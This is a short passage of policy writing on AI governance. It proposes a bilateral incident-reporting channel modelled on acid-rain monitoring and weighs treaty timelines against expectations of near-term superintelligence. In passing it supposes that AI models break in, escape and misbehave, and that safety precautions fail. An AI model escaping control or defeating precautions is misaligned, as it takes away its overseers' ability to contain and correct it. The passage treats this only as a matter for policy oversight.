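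The incident channel could do on a small scale what the sulphur stations did. If both governments promptly reported break-ins and escapes, including those that harmed nobody abroad, they would build a shared record of how often models misbehave and which precautions fail. They could later use that record to agree on limits. MIRI also proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building before the full halt, and the OECD essay suggests a framework convention, which would begin with general commitments. The acid-rain negotiators took six years to move from a general commitment to a percentage cut, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years doubt that governments have that long.
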